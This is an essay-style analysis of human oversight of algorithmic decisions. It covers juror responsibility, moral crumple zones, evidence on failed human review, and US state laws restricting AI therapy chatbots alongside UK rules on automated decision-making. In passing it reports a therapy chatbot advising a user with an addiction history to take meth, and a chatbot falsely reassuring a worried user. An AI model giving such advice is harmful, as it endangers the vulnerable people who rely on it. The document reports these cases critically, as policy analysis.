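The person's job determines what knowledge and power they need. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs to know how the system reached the result, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame doesn't need that knowledge or power.

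Displayed empathy is most useful for helping people deal with a system, as when a doctor gently explains a diagnosis that software has made. It might also make a decision seem more legitimate without justifying it. Crootof and colleagues warn that a person who doesn't understand how an algorithm reached its result can only make up reasons afterwards. A chatbot that writes sympathetic letters for a separate decision program would have the same problem.

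Dignity is harder to assess. On the stronger view that Crootof and colleagues describe, a human's presence itself shows respect, so no AI could take the human's place. On the weaker view, the human matters because she listens to the affected person's circumstances or lets him contest the result. An AI that did these things well could protect much of his dignity, if what he told it could change the outcome.

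Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, gives a reason to prefer the stronger view. She argues that seeing another person as an individual takes continual effort, and that law at its best helps people get better at it. A judge who has to face a disabled claimant may learn to see disabled people differently, and that chance is lost if software decides. But she also reports that employers won 92% of court cases in the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. Judges had many chances to learn in those years, and the claimants who lost may have gained little from anything the judges learned.

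### Should judges be people who could be judged?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment without assuming that humans judge better. Their principle, role-reversibility, is that people who judge others in a democracy should themselves be liable to judgment. A juror who convicts a burglar today could stand trial for burglary next year. She can therefore tell the defendant that the same law binds them both, and he can see the trial as something citizens like him carry out and might one day carry out on her. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when robots can be defendants. An AI can't go to prison or lose an allowance, so it can't share this liability with the people it judges.

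In a review of their article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Frank Pasquale applies the idea to cases like the carer's. He thinks claimants are owed a hearing before someone who can understand at a gut level what it means to lose benefits. He also cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that whoever hears a case must decide it. Even a sympathetic officer would fail that test if she only took the carer's call and typed his answers into the program.

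It's unclear how much reversal the principle requires. A federal judge could in theory be tried for robbing a shop, but has little reason to expect it. In Canada, an officer who is a citizen can't be removed from the country, yet may decide whether a foreign caregiver can stay on compassionate grounds. Justice Campbell wanted officers to imagine themselves in the applicant's place, and most of them could do no more than that. A defender of the principle could reply that it's enough for the officer to live under Canadian law in general. That seems right, but it makes the principle less demanding, because the officer's own exposure to the law then has little to do with the decision she is making.

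Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility only serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, if the point is to stop the powerful from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, it may be enough that legislators and the voters who elect them have to live under the rules. This objection is less convincing where a rule leaves a lot to the decision-maker. Legislators can't weigh in advance every reason a carer might have for sending a form late, so whoever decides what counts as a good reason makes part of the rule.

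A later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Software can produce lenient results, since a programmer could tell it to halve every prison sentence. The claim that mercy can't be automated is more plausible if mercy also involves one vulnerable person choosing to spare another. A defendant might care about that, but he would probably care more about the length of his sentence and would take the lenient program over a merciless judge.

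### Jurors who thought someone else would decide

The best legal support for the idea that a decision-maker must feel responsible comes from an American death-penalty case, *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985). Bobby Caldwell shot and killed the owner of a grocery store while robbing it. At sentencing, his lawyers asked the jurors for mercy and told them that his life was in their hands. The prosecutor called this unfair and told the jurors that "your decision is not the final decision", because the state supreme court would automatically review a death sentence. The trial judge told the jurors that they needed to know about the review. They sentenced Caldwell to death, and the state supreme court split four to four, which left the sentence in place.

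The US Supreme Court set the sentence aside by five votes to three. Justice Marshall wrote that a death sentence can't rest on the decision of jurors who were led in court to believe that the responsibility lies elsewhere. Appeal courts generally presume that the jury was right, and they can't see the defendant or weigh a plea for mercy as jurors can. If the jurors left the real decision to the appeal court, Caldwell could die without anyone having decided that he should. The review also covered only death sentences, so jurors who wanted to pass the decision on had to choose death. Marshall thought many would be tempted, because the choice is so uncomfortable and because senior judges might seem to have more of a "right" to make it.

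The prosecutor's remarks changed nothing about the jury's legal position. The jurors had the same power and the same duty as before, and only their beliefs about their role were different. So it wasn't enough that they were formally responsible. But the Court valued their sense of responsibility mainly because it makes sentencing reliable. An AI feels no discomfort that it might want to escape, so it might judge carefully without any sense of responsibility. (Researchers could test whether a model decides less carefully when they tell it that a human will check its answer.)

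The ruling is also limited to capital sentencing. Justice O'Connor, whose vote Marshall needed, took a narrower view. She objected to the remarks because they were inaccurate and misleading, and thought the Constitution allowed courts to give jurors accurate information about later review.

Marshall's reasoning applies most directly to people who work with AI. An officer who finds a program's recommendation at the top of a file is in much the same position as Caldwell's jurors. She may assume that something better informed has already settled the matter, while the program's developer assumes that she will catch its mistakes. In that case nobody has really decided, and the carer's letter won't show this.

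Chakravarti, in *AI is showing up in court cases*, draws on the legal historian James Whitman to show how old the burden of judging is. Medieval Christian jurors were afraid to judge and punish because they believed both belonged to God. By the 1700s, courts had adopted the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt", which acknowledged jurors' hesitation. Whitman also suggested that requiring unanimity gives jurors "moral comfort", because twelve people share the responsibility.

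This is compatible with Marshall's reasoning, even though the law allows jurors to be comforted in one case and not in the other. All twelve jurors have heard the evidence, and any of them can prevent a unanimous verdict, whereas the appeal court in Caldwell's case could not have reconsidered mercy in the same way. Decision-makers can share responsibility if each of them actually decides. By that standard, an officer shares responsibility with a program only if she has made up her own mind.

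Chakravarti thinks jurors' unease is part of judging well, because it reminds them of what they are doing to another person. But it can distort their verdicts, as it did when juries acquitted plainly guilty defendants before *Woodson*. Feeling the weight of a decision makes people reluctant to convict, which is useful when the law is too harsh but can let a dangerous person go free.

### Could a company answer instead?

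If the carer only wants his money back, he doesn't need a person to answer for the decision. The agency can pay him whether an officer or a program made the mistake, and a developer with insurance can afford far more than a clerk. Discipline may even work better against a program, because a regulator who withdraws a faulty program stops every copy of it, while striking off one careless doctor leaves other careless doctors in practice.

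Current law doesn't always make this easy. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, proposes moving liability from people in the loop to people outside it, whose choices determine whether an AI product is safe. It also describes the problems claimants face today. Developers limit their liability by contract, the source of a harm is hard to trace, and claimants are less likely to recover anything. The woman with the red line would face these problems if a chatbot had falsely reassured her. Legislators could fix many of them without putting a person into each decision.

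Insurance has a different limitation, because it lets a company treat wrong refusals as a business expense. If compensating a hundred carers a year is cheaper than repairing the program, the company may prefer to pay. Doctors have insurance too, but it can't restore a lost licence. A law could also put an executive's career at stake, but she would answer for the whole system and probably couldn't tell the carer anything about his own case.

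Making the AI itself liable would be worse than either. Pasquale's Jotwell review cites a warning from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that companies could then use "robots as liability shields". He adds that someone could program a robot to look remorseful on its way to jail, but it would feel no regret. Displayed empathy could make this worse, because a convincing apology from the program might satisfy people who would otherwise have pursued the company. If the program told the carer it was deeply sorry, that would do little for him unless the agency also restored his payments.

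### The person who absorbs the blame

Putting a person in the loop can also protect the company. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Crootof and colleagues explain, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

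They give two examples from transport. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system and learned that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, which left the pilots' training materials inadequate. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it, and showed who had control in tiny type. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

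Doctors who sign AI drafts could end up in a similar position. If a clinic expects a doctor to approve a hundred drafts after her last appointment, she will answer for every missed warning sign, even though the clinic chose the software and the workload. The same worry applies to therapists in Illinois, who are fully responsible for what their AI tools do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and urges lawmakers to assign responsibility without making the person a scapegoat.

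This argument doesn't show that nobody should be answerable. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold a person responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The doctor with a hundred drafts has the power and probably the judgment, but not the time. A rule that requires an answerable person could also require her employer to give her enough time, and hold the employer answerable if it doesn't.

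### Do people catch the mistakes?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, goes further and argues that human oversight usually doesn't work. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend it. Some restrict decisions made solely by automated means, some leave the final decision to a person's discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight, which none of them defines. (Data-protection regulators have since tried to distinguish real from token review.)

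He finds little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. When London police checked matches from a live facial recognition system, they judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges do override the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court, but often to detain people whom the tool would release, and they are often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. People may also trust an algorithm's wrong advice more when it comes with an explanation.

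Green's larger complaint is that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department had chosen to use it.

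Courts can make a similar mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that changes none.

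Some of the evidence is more favourable to oversight. Green cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of its errors. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a Michigan program that accused people of unemployment fraud without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed, and 44% is still terrible, but the reviewers probably spared many people a false accusation. Green's evidence also predates today's language models. Reviewers might find it easier to check the reasons in a model's letter against a file than to check a bare risk score, or the fluent writing might make them less careful.

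Green's argument is strongest against rules that add a person at the end to check a machine's work. It's much weaker against rules that a person should decide in the first place, which he doesn't oppose. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show that any planned oversight works, and win public approval before they start. The more a decision depends on individual discretion, the smaller the role he would give the algorithm. Under this approach, software could check whether the carer's form was late, while an officer decided whether the carer had a good reason.

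### When a person should decide

For most of the agency's decisions, it would probably be enough if the carer could reach an officer who can reopen his case. A program that renews thousands of allowances correctly doesn't need a person to answer for each one, since nobody wants to question a renewal. But Green warns that a right to ask for human review helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and only after the harm is done. A gentle refusal letter could make this worse by discouraging the carer from asking. The agency could reduce the problem by putting an officer's name and phone number at the top of every refusal and continuing the payments until that officer has looked at the file.

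Waiting for a complaint isn't good enough when nobody can undo the harm. A court can repay a lost allowance, but it can't give back ten years in prison. In such cases I think it's worth having a person decide from the start, even if decisions become somewhat less consistent, because somebody should have to face the defendant and be convinced that the punishment is right. Displayed empathy can't substitute for this, because kind words don't make a sentence acceptable if no one was willing to impose it in person.

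A rule can't make an official feel responsible for her decisions, but it can forbid practices that make her feel less responsible. The Supreme Court, for example, stopped prosecutors from telling jurors that someone else would make the real decision. Similarly, an agency could have officers write down a preliminary decision before they see the program's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help.

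## How do health and therapy regulators treat AI that shows empathy?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, explicitly covers empathy in its rules on AI. It reserves therapy for licensed professionals and bars them from leaving certain tasks to software, including comforting clients.

Under the Act, "therapeutic communication" covers any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that aims to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural health concerns. Its examples include reflecting a client's feelings, suggesting strategies, agreeing on treatment goals, and "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to a person in distress. A licensed professional may not let AI "directly interact with clients" in any of these ways.

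"Empathy" in the Illinois ban has to mean displayed empathy. If it required a feeling, a chatbot that felt nothing could never offer it, and this part of the ban would prohibit something impossible. The drafters seem to have assumed that software can comfort a client as a therapist does, at least as far as the client can tell. So Illinois treats an AI's displayed empathy as real enough to forbid, but that empathy can't satisfy the requirement that a licensed person provide the therapy.

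### What a therapist may hand over

Therapists in Illinois may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping notes. They stay fully responsible for what the software produces. To use AI for supplementary support when sessions are recorded or transcribed, therapists must tell the client in writing what the software is for and get consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

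AI may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. But the Act bars her from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if she reviews the results. In the blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, levon003, who is not a lawyer, suggests this could rule out any tool that infers a client's state from a session transcript. On that reading, a therapist could legally use a program that proposes a course of treatment for her to check, but not one that flags possible signs of suicidal thinking, even if she checked them.

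That seems backwards. Recognising what someone feels is cognitive empathy, the kind readers discount least when they know it comes from an AI. Legislators may have doubted, as levon003 does, that software can do this reliably. But unreliable software is at least as dangerous when it recommends treatment, and in that case legislators trusted the therapist to catch mistakes.

It is less clear whether a therapist may send a comforting message that AI drafted. The law firm Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) advises that professionals can endorse and deliver AI-generated communications that they judge appropriate. The word "directly" in the Act supports this reading, since a message that passes through the therapist isn't a direct interaction between the client and the software. However, therapists may use AI only for administrative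 and supplementary support, and the Act defines both in ways that exclude therapeutic communication. A regulator could argue that drafting a comforting message is neither. If Orrick is right, therapists' clients, like patients who get signed drafts from their doctors, have to trust that the therapist read the message before sending it.

### Who may still offer comfort

Suppose that the carer who lost his allowance lives in Illinois and writes that he can't go on looking after his mother. The reply "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that you're frightened" may be legal or illegal, depending on whether a person or an AI sent it.

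| Who sends the reply | Likely position under the Illinois Act |
|---|---|
| His licensed counsellor | Legal |
| A chatbot that the counsellor runs for her clients | Illegal, because AI is offering therapeutic communication directly |
| An app that advertises AI therapy | Illegal, because no licensed professional conducts the therapy |
| A general chatbot that claims no therapeutic role | Probably legal, though the boundary is unclear |
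| A volunteer who has had depression, using software that suggests kinder wording | Probably legal, as peer support |
| His priest | Legal, if the counselling is explicitly faith-based and he doesn't present it as clinical |
| A chatbot that his psychiatrist runs | Unclear, because the definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians |

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that is publicly available and doesn't claim to offer therapy. A peer supporter needs experience of mental illness or of recovery from substance use, but no training. The volunteers in the TalkLife trial, who used software to make their replies more empathic, could therefore probably continue in Illinois if they had that experience. A social worker would need a lawyer's advice before using the software in the same way.

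levon003 takes the exemptions further and concludes that spiritual chatbots remain legal and that language models may still write peer-style advice. The definitions don't obviously support this. They describe religious counselling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as the work of people with lived experience, which a chatbot doesn't have. A developer would do better to call the product self-help. levon003 admits to having no idea where therapy ends and self-help begins, and the Act doesn't explain it either.

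The Act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, music therapists and anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Psychiatrists are physicians, so the limits on delegating work to AI don't bind them. Read literally, the Act would also stop psychiatrists from providing psychotherapy themselves, since only a "licensed professional" may conduct it. Legislators can hardly have intended that, and presumably meant to leave physicians to the medical licensing laws. But a psychiatrist may therefore have more freedom than a counsellor to let a chatbot comfort patients.

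The Act therefore protects a licensed role and doesn't try to reserve empathy for humans. Anyone may still console a friend, and a frightened person may still turn to a general chatbot. The Act also restricts unlicensed humans. Orrick warns companies that health coaches are not licensed professionals, so even a warm, experienced coach who offered therapy would break the same rule as a therapy app.

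### What Illinois wanted

*Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from IDFPR, the state department that enforces the Act, lists its aims as to protect patients from unqualified AI products, to protect vulnerable children, and to protect "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". Its main example of harm is a news report of a therapy chatbot that advised a fictional user with a history of addiction to take "a small hit of meth". Nobody quoted in the release objects that an AI's empathy is fake.

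If tests showed that a chatbot was as safe as a therapist, the Act's aim of protecting patients would be a weaker reason to ban it. The Act's purpose clause refers to "unregulated" AI systems, which might suggest that a regulated one would be acceptable, but the ban makes no exception for regulated systems. The aim of protecting jobs would still apply, perhaps more strongly, because a better chatbot threatens more jobs. It is hard to tell how much each aim contributed to the law, since the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers helped shape it and both chambers passed it unanimously.

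IDFPR can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't give clients a right to sue. According to Particle's *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, a news aggregator's summary, the department acts on complaints from the public, and Ash Therapy, an AI therapy provider, blocked users in Illinois until the law's requirements were clearer.

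People may well complain when a chatbot insults them, but complaints are a poor way to find the replies that worry critics most, because someone comforted with bad advice may be grateful. The woman with the red line slept well after her chatbot's reply, and would have seen no reason to complain even if she had lupus.

### Other states regulate the claim, the relationship or the risk

Several states have followed Illinois, though counts differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), published by the app company Veisund, covers only laws that could be read at an official source and lists bans on AI therapy in Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont. Tennessee's law, in force since July 2026, only prohibits advertising an AI as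 a qualified mental health professional, but it is the one law here under which Moen thinks a person can sue.

Nevada's law came into force a month before Illinois's. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies to state or imply that their AI can provide professional mental health care, or to call it a therapist, a psychiatrist or a doctor. It also forbids them to offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care "if provided by a natural person". The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. Because the second ban compares the system's conduct with a person's, regulators can apply it without determining what lies behind that conduct. General chatbots mostly fall outside this ban because nobody programmed them specifically for therapy.

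*As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026), from the Californian news organisation CalMatters, describes "Psychologist", a chatbot character that presents itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening" and answers anxious messages with reassurance. In Nevada the name alone would probably break the law. If the company renamed the character "Good Listener" and left its replies unchanged, it would have a better defence, but it could still lose if it had built the character to treat anxiety.

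Nevada restricts professionals' use of AI more than Illinois does, limiting it to administrative tasks. Professionals must check the accuracy of any notes or analysis the AI produces. The rules also apply to psychiatrists. Breaking them is unprofessional conduct, for which professionals answer to their licensing boards. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers.

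Rhode Island copied most of the Illinois Act in June 2026 but changed the clause about empathy. The amended bill prohibits AI from therapeutic communication with clients "without an established relationship" in which a professional has agreed to diagnose and treat them. Taken at face value, that wording means a counsellor's chatbot could answer the carer at two in the morning once she had taken him on as a client, and she wouldn't have to write every empathetic message herself. In its own summary, the Rhode Island General Assembly instead emphasizes that the law ensures professionals always make the therapeutic decisions.

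Another Rhode Island law, on AI companions, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). In May, the Rhode Island Senate's *Notice of Meeting* (2026) described the bill as requiring companies to notify users that the companion "does not have human emotions". This requirement is closer to the authenticity objection than anything in the therapy laws, but it may not change much for users, since a similar banner made no detectable difference in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Moen counts twelve companion laws in eleven states, led by New York and California, that require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. So most of the law on chatbots that comfort people allows them to do so under certain conditions.

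Utah takes that approach even with chatbots that look like therapists. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) lets a company offer a mental health chatbot if it discloses that the chatbot is an AI before first use, again after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell what users write or use it to choose which advertisements they see. Exploiting users' confidences this way would be close to what Danaher calls betrayal.

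Utah also gives companies a way to defend themselves if the state accuses them of practising without a licence. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) requires a written policy, filed with the state, that describes how licensed therapists take part in developing the chatbot and how the company puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. The company must also test, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed therapist. None of the required tests concerns warmth. The law also states that nothing in this section recognises the chatbot as a licensed therapist, so good performance can protect the company from liability but doesn't satisfy the identity rule.

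California nearly adopted something closer to the Illinois model. Its law already forbids AI developers to imply that a licensed professional is providing the care, including by using protected titles, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Senate Bill 903 would have gone further. The office of Senator Padilla, the bill's lead author, said professionals could use AI as a tool, but that it "cannot be the professional itself". The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

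Newsom objected that the restrictions were too broad because they would have required professionals to approve even routine screening results, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). But he signed AB 1979, which prohibits AI from independently performing functions reserved to licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. On the same day he vetoed a bill to protect clinicians who override an algorithm. California clinicians therefore keep the final judgment but gain no new protection when they overrule their employer's software.

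### Insurance denials

Some states also require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. An insurer that uses AI in its reviews must also make sure it takes account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. The Act therefore combines an identity rule with a consideration rule. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to personally review each denial on grounds of medical necessity.

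Displayed empathy plays no part in these laws. A physician who refuses a claim in one cold sentence can comply if she has weighed the patient's case, and a kind letter doesn't make up for failing to weigh it. The laws also restrict refusals more than approvals. California's doesn't stop software from approving a claim, because patients need far more protection from a wrong refusal than from a wrong approval.

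These rules don't guarantee that the physician weighs each file, just as a doctor's signature doesn't guarantee that she read an AI's draft. Not every state has them, either. Nevada's legislature passed a bill restricting insurers' use of AI in deciding whether to approve treatment in advance, but the governor vetoed it, according to ungovr, a tracker of state laws. He had signed the ban on AI therapy, so Nevada law more clearly restricts chatbots from acting as therapists than it restricts insurers from using AI to help deny coverage for therapy.

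### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, by contrast, a state-approved pilot began in October 2026 in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

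The stages give the state evidence about errors. If the true rate of serious mistakes were 3%, the chance of finding none among 100 patients would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean record after 100 patients therefore makes a rate above 3% unlikely, but the rate could still be 1% or 2%. A clean record after 500 patients would make a rate above about 0.6% unlikely. An error rate of 0.6% may be good enough for a cream that a patient can stop using, but it would be high for a drug that can kill.

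The physicians check whether the AI chose a suitable treatment, not whether it was kind. Acne can be humiliating, and a teenager may care a good deal about how the AI asks its questions. But a curt system could pass every stage if it prescribed correctly, and a gentle manner should not help a system pass if it prescribed badly.

Utah could hardly run the same kind of trial for empathy yet. A physician can compare the AI's prescription with the one she would have written, but there is no agreed right answer for empathy. When two residents acted out the same case in Google's video trial, their scores for how well the patient's concerns were handled barely agreed. To loosen a conduct rule in stages, a regulator would first need a measure that reviewers could apply consistently.

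The pilots do show that AI's performance can be a reason to change a rule about who may prescribe. Only licensed people could prescribe these treatments before, and the state is now letting software do so because it expects the software's record to justify less supervision.

### From "cannot" to "should not"

In 2019 the Topol Review, led by the American cardiologist Eric Topol, advised the UK government on how to prepare health workers for AI and other digital technology. Topol and his colleagues hoped that machines would give clinicians more time for patients, and treated empathy as a human skill that AI could not replicate.

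If "replicate" means producing words that readers find empathic, the claim held for about four years, until ChatGPT outscored physicians in the Ayers study. If it means caring about a patient, the claim may still be right. A workforce plan based on the claim needs to specify which meaning it uses, because the two support different reasons for keeping staff. A hospital that kept nurses because only people can sound kind would no longer have that reason, but one that kept them because only they will come back at six o'clock to check on a patient still would.

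Professional bodies have since based their positions more on safety and responsibility than on what AI can't do. In October 2025, the World Medical Association adopted a "physician-in-the-loop" principle, which keeps physicians responsible for medical decisions informed by AI. The following month, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory that warned the public not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment and urged developers to prevent unhealthy dependence on them. The worry about dependence applies to AI that shows too much empathy, since people would be unlikely to depend on chatbots they found cold.

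In an American Psychiatric Association survey that Padilla's office cited in support of Senate Bill 903, 80% of members were "very or moderately concerned" that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. Social workers' associations have backed the bans or explained them to members. NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, for example, says the state's law covers any system that a company markets as a substitute for licensed providers. These bodies represent people whose work AI might replace, which is a reason to look closely at their evidence but not to dismiss it, since the chatbot that recommended meth would have been dangerous no matter who complained about it.

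### When the alternative is no therapist

The main argument against the bans is that many people who want a therapist can't get one. *States Ban AI-Driven Treatments for Mental Health*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that language models lower the cost of therapy, work around the clock and ease the shortage of professionals, so banning them "will do more harm than good". It also criticizes Illinois and Nevada for treating systems that follow accepted clinical practice the same as untested ones. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* similarly argues that the state may be denying residents a safe and effective new treatment.

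The argument implies that we should compare the chatbot with what its users would get without it. To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 people use an AI therapy app, and that a ban leads 10 of them to see a therapist while the other 90 get nothing. If the average benefit of seeing a therapist is 1 and of getting nothing is 0, the ban produces a total benefit of 10, and the app produces 100 times its average benefit per person. So the ban does better only if the app's average benefit is less than a tenth of a therapist's. A supporter of the ban therefore has to think either that it will move many people into real therapy or that the app does almost no good, perhaps because a few disasters cancel out a lot of mild benefit.

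The Illinois Act doesn't pay for any therapists, and it is unclear from pooled trials whether chatbots reduce symptoms of depression. Displayed empathy alone is weak support for the argument that chatbots improve access to care. Someone without a therapist needs actual help, and a comforting chatbot that doesn't provide it could delay their search for something better.

The ban also leaves most of those 90 people able to use a general chatbot, which the Illinois Act probably doesn't cover. If Ash Therapy's former users in Illinois did that, they moved from a product built for mental health to one that wasn't. Supporters of the ban could answer that a general chatbot at least doesn't convince users that they are in treatment, so they may keep looking for a therapist. I find that plausible for some users, but it is a small benefit compared with losing a product that might have been safer.

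A stronger reply is that the access argument would also justify letting unlicensed people practise therapy. Licensing laws have always turned away some willing helpers to protect clients from bad ones. But Illinois accepted the access argument for people. The Act's purpose includes "respecting individual choice and access to community-based and faith-based mental health support", and its exemptions let untrained peers and priests go on helping. Legislators could argue that a bad peer supporter harms a few people, whereas a faulty chatbot repeats its mistake in every conversation. That justifies testing chatbots more strictly than peers, but not banning even those that pass.

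Utah's law fits the access argument better, but it relies heavily on trust in companies. A company writes its own safety policy, runs its own tests and files the policy with the state, which isn't required to approve it. A person with no therapist would be better protected if someone outside the company had to check the chatbot's conversations, with lighter checks as its record improved, much as doctors now check Nolla's prescriptions.

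## What counts as human involvement in an automated decision?

Utah lets software prescribe and has people check its work, less often as its record improves. Data-protection law covers similar arrangements in every field, from loans to welfare payments, and how it treats them depends largely on whether a person had real influence over the result. Regulators have therefore had to specify what a person must do for a decision to count as human.

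Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect someone. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

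### The three steps of the test

The UK restrictions on automated decision-making (ADM) apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, explains these conditions in draft guidance dated 31 March 2026.

According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision is a conclusion that someone or something reaches after analysis and that may affect a person's rights or how others treat them. For example, a lettings platform's software makes a decision when it blocks a lease after analysing a person's letting history and landlords' ratings, but a shop's software doesn't make one when it rejects a type of payment card that the owner chose not to accept.

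This could have an awkward result for the carer who lost his allowance because he was in hospital when his form was due. An agency could argue that software that stops payments whenever a form is late only applies a rule and makes no decision. Software that took his reasons into account would be making a decision, so using it would bring more legal duties. The argument should fail in his case because the agency's own rule makes an exception for good reasons.

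A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights, for example by refusing a benefit or visa or imposing a fine. An effect is "similarly significant" if it has an equivalent impact on someone's life, as when software refuses an online credit application. Film recommendations usually have neither effect. Freezing a bank account might ruin one customer and only annoy another, and the ICO advises organisations that can't tell which customers would be seriously affected to protect all of them.

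Under Article 22A of the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article doesn't define "meaningful" and only requires people applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations about which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

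The ICO recommends considering the steps together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision will probably also look for the human in the wrong place. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts arriving patients by urgency. The software decides who waits before a doctor makes any diagnosis, so the doctor's diagnoses don't show human involvement in that decision.

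### Real influence, before it is too late

According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, human involvement is meaningful only if the person can influence the decision before the organisation applies it and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". The draft guidance adds that reviewers should understand the system's logic and limitations and consider the relevant facts for every person, so checking a sample isn't enough.

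Designing a system or only typing in its data doesn't count as human involvement in its decisions. Designers do their work long before the system makes a decision about anyone in particular, and people who only type in data leave the decision to the software.

The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), expected later in the year. The details may therefore change, but the ICO had already rejected token human involvement under the old law.

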